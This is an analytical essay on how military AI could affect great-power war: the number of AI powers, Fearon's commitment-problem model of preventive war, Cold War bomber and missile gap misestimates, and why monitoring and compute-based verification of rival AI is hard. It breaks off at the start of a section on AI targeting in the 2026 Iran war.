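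Even the number of wars is debatable. Levy's list splits the Thirty Years' War into four wars. It also includes five great-power wars in the twentieth century, whereas Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, counts three, and arguably none since 1945. The Korean War qualifies only if China was already a great power in 1950.

Even with better definitions, there would be few cases to compare. Hopf notes that Waltz relied on just three systems: the multipolar ones before each world war and the bipolar Cold War. The Cold War is also the only bipolar system in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The statistics therefore give little reason to expect peace from two AI-armed powers or war from five. They point most clearly to the danger that a war among five would draw in more powers.

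### How many AI powers there are

In *The AI Balance of Power* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 per cent.

The American and Chinese shares of computing power together came to 90 per cent, far above the half that Wayman required for bipolarity. But the American share was five times as large, so by computing power alone the system was close to having a single leader. The gap in models is narrower. In late 2026 the strongest models on the market come from three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and only some months behind.

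These are measures of latent strength. Russia's nuclear arsenal is a good reason to count it as a great power too, as Motin (2024) does in *Two's Company*, whatever its position in AI. The world therefore has two leading AI powers and at least three great powers. The two counts would match only if AI became so important in war that a large nuclear arsenal no longer made up for lagging in AI.

Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2026 that the number of AI-armed powers may grow. Governments are spending heavily on defence and trying to depend less on foreign technology. The EU, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine have growing industries in AI for both civilian and military use. Companies and armed forces are working more closely together, which could help smaller countries concentrate their limited resources. If investors lose patience with the cost of the most advanced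 models, competition may shift to cheap, open ones that are good enough for most purposes.

Chatham House separates the race to build the best models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. This account of how the market could change is persuasive, but it does not show that there will be more great powers. A country can use AI widely and skilfully while running foreign models on foreign chips, and a supplier could cut off updates or new chips in a crisis. Downloaded models make the country more independent, because they are hard to take back, but they do not enable it to build the next generation.

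Segal gives a reason to expect the opposite. If advanced models keep requiring huge amounts of money and energy, and can also speed up AI development, the countries behind may never catch up. More countries could use capable AI while, at the same time, fewer compete to build the best models.

### Private laboratories

Earlier great powers bought weapons from private firms. Krupp, for example, built guns to military order, and the army then owned them. The leading AI laboratories instead develop their models mainly for civilian customers, and they know more about the models than the governments that want to use them. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, according to Segal, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

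A laboratory can also try to set terms for its own government, which no Prussian gunmaker did with Frederick the Great. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were using its Claude model in operations against Iran.

The East India Company is a closer parallel in some ways, since it had its own army and fought its own wars. But that army served in Asia, and Britain did not rely on it to hold off France in Europe, whereas the United States may come to rely on a few AI laboratories for its main military advantage over China.

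This does not make the laboratories great powers, because they have no territory or armies and their data centres stand on land that governments control. Segal thinks they could become far more dangerous, and perhaps even able to seize power, if they achieved superintelligence. For now, they mainly make a state's strength harder to define, because a government may not be able to use all of its companies' capabilities. China has tried to reduce this problem with a policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of civilian technology to its armed forces.

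### The closest historical system

The present distribution of AI capability most resembles the Cold War around 1960. The United States was well ahead of its only serious rival, and everyone else was far behind both. Some allies did not want to depend on American protection, and France tested its own atomic bomb in 1960. European governments that want their own AI have a similar motive.

The rivalry between the United States and China resembles the Cold War less closely in economics. The American and Soviet economies had few ties, whereas the United States and China compete for some of the same people and supplies. China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones, and both countries want advanced chips from Taiwan.

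Neither the United States nor China can pass the buck to anyone else, which is the condition Waltz considered safest. Smaller AI powers can, and most have good reason to let the United States bear the cost of keeping up with China. If several of them learned to build leading models on their own chips, eighteenth-century Europe would become a better comparison, and the United States could pass the buck too.

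## Military AI and the speed of power shifts

A great power that is falling behind may decide to fight while it still can, no matter how many other powers there are. German leaders risked a general war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to be too strong for them by about 1917. But war harms every side, so Russia should have been able to offer Germany something better than war, such as a promise not to threaten Austria-Hungary in the Balkans.

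*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why that promise would have been worthless. Once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one, and nobody could have held Russia to its word. This commitment problem is more dangerous the faster power shifts.

### When a declining state prefers war

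In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. The rising state would win a war now with probability p1, and a war in any later period with a higher probability, p2. The discount factor d is the present value of 1 unit that arrives next period. Receiving the whole prize in every period is worth 1/(1 − d), which is 10 if d is 0.9. C is the declining state's one-time cost of war.

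The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, so for the declining state, fighting now is worth:

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − C

If it waits, the most its rival can give it this period is the whole prize, worth 1. Next period the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war. The declining state will then get what a war would be worth to it at that point, (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − C, which it discounts by d because it has to wait a period. It prefers to fight now if:

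(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − C > 1 + d[(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − C]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives:

1 − p1 − (1 − d)C > 1 − dp2 − d(1 − d)C

Collecting terms gives the condition for war:

dp2 − p1 > (1 − d)²C

Suppose d is 0.9, C is 2 and p1 is 0.4:

| | Slow shift (p2 = 0.42) | Fast shift (p2 = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| dp2 − p1 | −0.022 | 0.14 |
| (1 − d)²C | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Value of fighting now | 4 | 4 |
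| Highest possible value of waiting | 4.42 | 2.8 |
| Result | Peace | War |

With the fast shift, the rising state cannot buy peace even by handing over the entire prize this period.

The model assumes that both states know p1 and p2, that only a war can stop the shift, that the rising state cannot give away any of its new strength, and that neither state is especially averse to risk. It leaves out allies. In the model, the two states fight even though they agree exactly about who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival.

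The result depends heavily on patience. If d is 0.99, even a rise to 0.42 leads to war, because a one-time cost of 2 is small compared with a prize worth 100. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also considers wars that permanently destroy a fraction f of the prize. Very patient states then fight if the rising state's chance of winning increases in one period by more than f/(1 − f). If war destroys a tenth of the prize, the increase must be more than about 0.11. If war destroys half or more, no increase is big enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1.

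In both versions, the danger comes from how far the balance of power shifts between one bargain and the next. A shift is therefore fast if it happens before states can negotiate a new bargain, and AI could easily shift the balance that quickly if talks were as slow as SALT I.

A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon thinks fear of decline made German leaders much readier to risk war in 1914, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

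### How fast AI is changing

The shifts that alarmed governments before 1914 were slow compared with AI. The German fleet grew about 8 per cent a year relative to Britain's between 1898 and 1914, and Russia's Great Programme would have enlarged its army by about 9 per cent a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier study in which the cost fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another, so the rate depends a lot on the test.

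Falling costs help followers as well as the leader, so they are not a measure of how quickly the leader is pulling ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced models.

Progress at the frontier is a better guide. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. The first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024, and the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since then. Other models have gained 6 points a year. A country six months behind would trail by 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one, so the same delay matters more when progress is fast.

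A lead could also grow by itself if AI speeds up AI research, though the companies' reports on this differ. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, was more positive in an interview reported by The News International in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

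OpenAI's figure counts completed tasks, while DeepMind's October report concerns overall progress, so the two are compatible. If AI did half the work of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast. IFP, a Washington think tank, similarly finds good evidence that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but says it is much less clear how far this would accelerate AI itself.

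Some forecasters expect the acceleration soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. The update put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. A rival government that believed this would have about a year to decide how to respond.

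### From better models to stronger armed forces

None of these figures measures military strength, or even measures ordinary usefulness very well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 trial of six models on the organisation's own work. The six included the two models that led its index, but none met the standard it sets for employees.

An AI breakthrough takes time to become military power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of an AI that produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. People still have to set up the factories and make thousands of decisions about production, training and tactics, and different parts of an organisation will want different things. Fearon therefore thinks the biggest military advantage may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, which depends at least as much on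 its politics and institutions as on its models. Germany faced similar delays after Britain launched *Dreadnought*.

Slow adoption can keep the peace in Powell's version of the model. Suppose a new AI system would raise a country's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.6 once its forces had fully adopted it, and that war would destroy a tenth of the prize. If adoption takes one year and the rivals bargain once a year, the rise of 0.2 is well above the limit of 0.11, so a patient rival attacks. If adoption takes four years, the chance rises by only 0.05 a year, and every year some bargain is better for both sides than war.

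Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection in 2025, expected general-purpose AI that outperforms people to arrive no earlier than the 2030s, and armed forces to need more than a few years after that to adopt it widely. His first estimate now looks late compared with newer forecasts, but the second could still be right, because armies would still have to retrain even if models develop faster.

Cyber operations are the main exception. A government can use a new model against a rival's networks without building a factory or teaching a whole army to fight differently, so this part of the military balance could shift almost as fast as the models improve. How much that matters depends on what cyberattacks can do. Stealing plans or disrupting supplies would help in a war, but would frighten a rival less than a reliable way to disable its nuclear weapons.

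Slow adoption also helps countries that are behind. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach the most advanced AI first, because it expects to be better at putting it to use. China would then have good reason to spy on American projects but little reason to destroy them.

The gap between models is small enough to make this plausible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and China's Alibaba 1,449, which implies that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 per cent of the time. China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. A follower might therefore copy a model within months but be able to run far fewer copies of it.

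### Attacking a rival's AI programme

Some Americans argue that their country must race to build superintelligence because whoever builds it first will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that if this is true and other governments know it, they have a strong reason to attack the American programme before it succeeds. These governments might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. They might even use small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited.

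Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a state could race without its rivals trying to stop it. The rivals might not understand what is at stake, they might think they could win the race themselves, or the state might keep its project secret, though a project of that size would be very hard to hide. They also point out that if AI improved military strength gradually, other countries could keep up with projects of their own, and the first to build superintelligence would have no decisive advantage.

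The argument is directed at people who already think superintelligence would be decisive, and it works well against them. It is not meant to show that they are right, and it is much less useful for judging whether a preventive war is likely.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would act to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. It is hard to imagine a government taking that risk over a technology that still looks harmless.

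They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might then accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962. But Kennedy chose a blockade instead of an air strike, so the crisis is better evidence that leaders will take risks to pressure a rival than that they will attack one. A crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories is easier to imagine. Fear of falling behind in AI could make either side less willing to back down, even if it would never have started a war over AI alone.

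Rivals' disbelief in an AI system's abilities is also less reliable protection than it may seem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If they saw a board-game program that way, they are unlikely to ignore a system that does most of a laboratory's research.

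Nuclear weapons are a stronger reason to expect restraint. In Powell's version of the model, a war that destroys half or more of the prize is never worth starting. But this assumes that war would be as destructive after the shift in power as before it. If superintelligence let the rising state win later without suffering retaliation, that state would no longer have to leave its rival anything, and a patient rival might prefer even a terrible war now. The danger of preventive war therefore depends largely on whether AI could protect a state from nuclear retaliation. Fearon has argued that it could not, and if governments agree with him, they have little reason to attack.

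In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war to be unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. A state with a monopoly might expect an easy victory, and would know that its advantage would not last. The United States was in a similar position from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. That precedent is reassuring, but it is only one case, and AI might be able to improve itself, which nuclear weapons could not do.

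By the same reasoning, small, covert attacks are more likely than war. In the model, a lower cost of attacking (C) makes a smaller shift in power worth acting on. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, so a government might try them even if they would probably fail. It could corrupt a model, sabotage a power supply or threaten researchers. Threats of retaliation work badly against such attacks because the victim might never be sure who was responsible. Protecting the targets works better, but it costs money and slows down research, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

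Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to powerful AI, so a quick and open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks a faster race is more dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's model supports Brundage's conclusion for a different reason. In the model, a fast shift in power leads to war even though the states know everything about each other's strength.

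### Making restraint believable

A rising state that wants to avoid a preventive attack has to convince its rivals that it will not exploit its future strength. Patell and Guest discuss how the United States might do this and why it would be difficult. A government can normally make a promise credible by accepting a penalty for breaking it, for example by staking its reputation. But a country with overwhelming power might no longer care what others thought of it, and a fine that looks enormous today might be trivial to an economy that AI had made many times larger. The country's leaders could also be replaced, or become more aggressive once they had the chance.

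They suggest measures that would remove the option, such as hardware limits on what AI systems can do. Many of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. Simpler measures may still help, because real governments are less certain than the states in the model. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. If the rival gives each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, it sees a one in eight chance of disaster. Measures that halve the last probability reduce this to one in sixteen, which might be enough to make war look like the worse risk.

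The rising state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the eighteenth-century practice of compensation this way, since it gave rivals less reason to attack a state that had grown. A country pulling ahead in AI could similarly let its rivals buy more chips or use its models.

Such transfers could create a new commitment problem, because chips are themselves a source of strength. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. In a later result of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, the two sides can keep bargaining and never need to fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as ceding a mountain pass might.

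Sharing chips might be safer than sharing territory, because governments could hand chips over in small batches. This advantage would disappear if a country needed only a certain number of chips to build an AI that could rapidly improve itself. The batch that took the country past that number would shift power suddenly, as handing over a strategic mountain pass would, and the two governments might not know in advance which batch it was.

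## Military AI and the difficulty of judging a rival's strength

Unlike the states in Fearon's model, which agree exactly about who is stronger, real governments often disagree, and their disagreement alone can cause a war.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. If both think the western state has a 60 per cent chance of winning all the territory, the western state expects 50 from a war and its neighbour expects 30. Any division that gives the western state between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. If instead the western state thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and its neighbour thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, the western state will hold out for at least 60 and its neighbour for at least 50. Those demands total 110, more than the territory is worth, so no division can satisfy both.

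More generally, let p and q be the chances of winning that the two states give themselves, and let c and k be their costs of war as shares of the prize. No bargain will satisfy both if:

p + q − 1 > c + k

If each state's losses from war would equal at least half the value of the prize, this condition cannot hold, even if both are certain of winning. Nuclear weapons therefore make such a war much less likely, as long as both governments believe the weapons would reach their targets.

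Each government could try to correct the other's mistake, but Fearon explained why this often fails. A bargaining state has good reason to exaggerate its strength, so its rival discounts its claims. The state may also need to hide real strengths, because a rival that knew about them could prepare against them.

A government that overestimates its rival will usually accept a bargain more readily, but it may waste money on weapons. Britain ordered four extra battleships in 1909 to match German ships that never appeared. The United States made the same kind of mistake twice in the 1950s.

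### The bomber and missile gaps

Americans first saw the Bison, a Soviet jet bomber roughly comparable to the B-52, in 1954. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the Soviet Union flew the same ten bombers past the stand six times at an air show in July 1955, and American estimates of Soviet production rose. The US Air Force calculated that the Soviet Union would have more than a thousand Bisons by 1959. CIA analysts doubted that Soviet factories had enough machine tools to build that many, but they had little direct evidence. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that the details of strategic weapons programmes were among the Soviet Union's best-kept secrets.

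In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bison bombers. President Eisenhower's government used this evidence to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. It could not tell the public about the flights, however, so the argument over a "bomber gap" continued.

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American estimates of a coming "missile gap" followed. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal paper, blames the scare mainly on the impression these Soviet successes made, and concludes that the agency's estimates contributed to it without causing it. The CIA was judging its own work, but the estimates were certainly wrong:

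| Weapon | American estimate | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bison bombers, 1959 | More than 1,000 (Air Force) | About 150 built in all |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1960 | 35 (joint estimate), 50 (Air Force) | 4 |
| Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | 140–200 (joint estimate) | No more than 25 |

The Bison total and the figure of four missiles come from Weapons and Warfare, though some other counts of Bisons are lower. The forecast for 1961 appears in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, which also records that the Air Force's intelligence chief expected a number near the top of the range.

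CIA (1961) explained why Soviet missile numbers were so difficult to estimate. For most Soviet weapons, analysts could start from a fairly reliable count and project it forward. They had no such count for missiles, so they relied on indirect evidence and on what they knew of Soviet military thinking. From these, they could not tell that the first Soviet ICBM was too impractical to deploy in numbers and that the Soviet Union was waiting for a better one.

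According to the National Security Archive, the American Corona satellites operated from August 1960 to May 1972, and their photographs let analysts locate launch sites and make the count of launchers that had been missing. Early in 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, went through the photographs himself with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who firmly believed in the missile gap. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* reports that the Soviet launchers were large enough to spot easily, but none appeared in the pictures. By September the official estimate of Soviet missiles had fallen to no more than 25.

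Establishing that the Soviet Union did not have hundreds of missiles took more than a year of photographs, because a single picture could prove that a missile existed but ruling out hundreds required wide coverage. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961, before which missiles might still have been hidden in Siberia. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, had also supplied documents about Soviet missile problems, but they contradicted what officials expected, and nobody was yet sure how far to trust him.

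American leaders learned from better information that they were ahead, but the United States continued its build-up and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why arms control is so rare when arming costs both sides so much. They argue that monitoring shows a rival whether a state is keeping an agreement, but may also show the rival how to attack that state. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring can prove compliance without exposing the state's weaknesses.

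Suppose a state has 20 missile bases, and its rival fears that one of them holds missiles that a treaty would forbid. If the rival insists on at least a 50 per cent chance of finding them, its inspectors must visit ten bases chosen at random. But if seeing eight bases would teach the rival enough to destroy the whole force, the state will allow only seven visits. The two may then be unable to agree on a treaty even if both want one.

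A state could escape this problem if its rival could check its forces without learning as much about them, or if those forces could survive even when the rival knew a lot. Missile submarines helped with both, since a rival could count them in port without learning where they would be at sea.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the example of the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. On-site inspections could help settle doubtful cases, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed on other matters, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban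 underground tests.

### Telling military from civilian technology

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, but these complicate some treaties more than others. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* explains the difference with two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether civilian and military versions are developed in the same way, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a treaty needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

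Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use a technology. It is high for cheap technologies with many uses. High integration makes inspections riskier, because an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many other weapons or commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe expect treaties to be easiest when a technology is distinguishable and has few uses. When it is hard to distinguish and in use everywhere, they expect a "dead zone" in which the monitoring a treaty needs is more than states will accept. They place the main cases as follows:

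| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Naval treaties without inspectors |
| Aircraft | Yes | Yes | Treaties that relied on intelligence or limited inspections |
| Long-range missiles before 1970 | No | No | Failed talks on a freeze |
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | No | SALT I and later treaties |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
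| Space technology since 1970 | No | Yes | Failed talks on anti-satellite weapons |
| AI | No | Yes | Vaynman and Volpe expect no agreement |

The paper covers 24 technologies, counted as 29 cases because some changed category. By its own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

The most useful cases are technologies whose military and civilian uses became easier or harder to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so American officials wanted to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known pads above ground. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and SALT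 I followed.

Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that by 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities but could not tell their civilian uses from their military ones. Silos and satellites were probably both necessary, since analysts could learn little from silos they could not photograph. The Soviet Union had also caught up in long-range missiles by then, which helped.

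A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The two governments signed a second SALT treaty on missiles in June 1979 while these talks were stuck, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too much about American satellites.

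Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside civilian plants. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Their worry was limited to nuclear secrets, because an inspector at a reactor learns very little about conventional weapons such as tanks.

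The record is less impressive than 23 out of 29 suggests. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support for their theory, although governments may simply never have wanted one. They also class aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 onwards, but fear of converted airliners was a major obstacle at Geneva in 1932. Their rules also exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. Much of military AI fits that description, so their forecast for AI extrapolates from weapons to a technology that is often only part of a weapon.

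The extrapolation is still reasonable because the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and an inspector might need to examine its inner workings to find out which. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with AI rather than what they own, although a violation would then come to light only after the damage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This could help states that want to reassure each other, but a state that benefits from hiding military AI among civilian systems would have little reason to label it.

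### What outsiders can see of military AI

Data centres are large and need a lot of electricity, so rivals can find many of them with satellites, as they once found missile silos. They can also estimate how many chips a data centre holds, but it is much harder to tell what the chips are being used for. A full data centre might be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or plan air strikes. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the most advanced AI.

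Laboratories also keep their best models to themselves for months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot currently see what happens inside AI companies. It proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Even assessors with unusual access may not learn enough. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence could support several interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so as not to help other developers.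 Coe and Vaynman's trade-off therefore appeared even between a company and assessors it had let in. Inspectors from a rival great power would presumably see less.

Test scores do not solve the problem of judging a rival's strength. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Without such a scale, a seven-point lead shows who is ahead on the tests but not how much the lead matters. Tests also use fixed questions, so they do not show how well a system would perform against an enemy that jams signals, plants false data and changes tactics.

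Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI changes the balance of power, and both sides might enter a war expecting to win. This is more likely because each government knows its own unreleased models but sees mainly the ones its rival has published. A careful government would allow for what it cannot see, but it could still badly overestimate or underestimate its rival.

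### Compute as a measure of strength

Governments have good reason not to judge a rival's AI strength by its compute, even though compute is the easiest part of an AI programme to count. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of this compute had typically been too high.

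Some outside researchers credit most progress at the frontier to growth in compute instead. But outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a company used, and if they overestimate it for recent models, they will give compute too much credit. Anthropic knows the figures for its own models, but not for other companies' models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

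Suppose one country has five times as much compute as another, and outsiders know this exactly. They estimate that both use it equally well, but their estimate for each country could be off by a factor of three in either direction. The country with more compute could then be anywhere from a little over half as strong as the other to 45 times as strong, so outsiders could not tell which was stronger even from an accurate count of chips.

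A laboratory's internal measurements can also be a poor guide to how capable its models are. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developers train it further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives several of the figures in Kaplan's reply. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can add abilities that pretraining loss does not reflect.

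These findings make compute agreements harder to design. Daley considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute, and a joint body would check their records against lists of chips. The treaty would give each side warning of the other's large training runs without capping them. It would be worth having only if neither side expected a small lead to become permanent. But the threshold, like a cap on compute, would have to change as algorithms improved, and the monitors would have to watch more and smaller data centres.

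backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's figures were very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user replied that Kaplan had described most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest ones might have used more compute. If so, a compute threshold could still catch the first model to reach a new level, but not later copies that use less compute.

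Daley adds that better monitoring can make the trade-off worse. AI that is better at analysing a data centre's records may catch more cheating, but it may also work out more of the owner's secrets from them.

### Spies, published models and combat

Governments can also learn about a rival's AI through espionage. A spy today might steal the model itself, which the spy's government could then test and use, whereas a spy in 1961 could photograph documents about a missile. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Testing a stolen model would also correct false estimates of the rival's AI, at least until the rival built a better model.

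Commercial competition also reveals much about a rival's AI. Companies sell access to their models, so foreign governments can test many of them. Companies also publish results to impress investors and influence policy. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, and a Chinese outlet drew attention to them within hours. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Chinese officials could learn from the news that Anthropic had a better model, but not what it could do in a war.

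Combat is the best test of what an armed force can do with its AI, and other governments watch it closely. But a campaign against a weaker enemy is weak evidence of how that force would perform in a war between great powers, and the software may have changed completely by the next war.

Secrecy can also keep the peace by making a rival cautious. Weapons and Warfare quotes Khrushchev's later admission that the first Soviet ICBM had been "only a symbolic counterthreat", but for several years Americans feared that he had many more missiles than he did. In October 1961 US Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced publicly that the United States was far ahead. The next year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness that Gilpatric had exposed. Correcting the false belief in a missile gap may therefore have contributed to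 the Cuban missile crisis.

This kind of caution requires a state to suspect that its rival has hidden strength. But a state may not suspect that a rival's AI has already broken into its military networks, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it could enter a confrontation without knowing. The rival could not easily deter it by revealing the break-in, because the state could then repair the flaw. The Soviet Union could display weapons in air shows and missile tests without losing them, but a government that demonstrates a cyberattack may be unable to use it again.

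## Military AI and the time left for decisions in a crisis

A government that has misjudged its rival can still avoid a war if it has time to discover the mistake. Before 1945 the great powers usually had that time, because armies moved slowly. Ambassadors spent years on the Belgian question, and in 1914 almost four weeks passed between the assassination of Franz Ferdinand and Austria's ultimatum to Serbia. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis.

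Time for talks helps only if armed forces can stay where they are without losing their value. Austrian and Russian troops could do so in 1912–13, but Germany's war plan in 1914 left no time to wait. AI could leave more forces unable to wait if it lets a rival find them and prepare to attack them before a cabinet can meet.

### Faster targeting in the Iran war

To carry out a strike, a military must detect a possible target, identify it, decide whether to hit it and send a weapon. The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best public evidence of how far AI can shorten this process.

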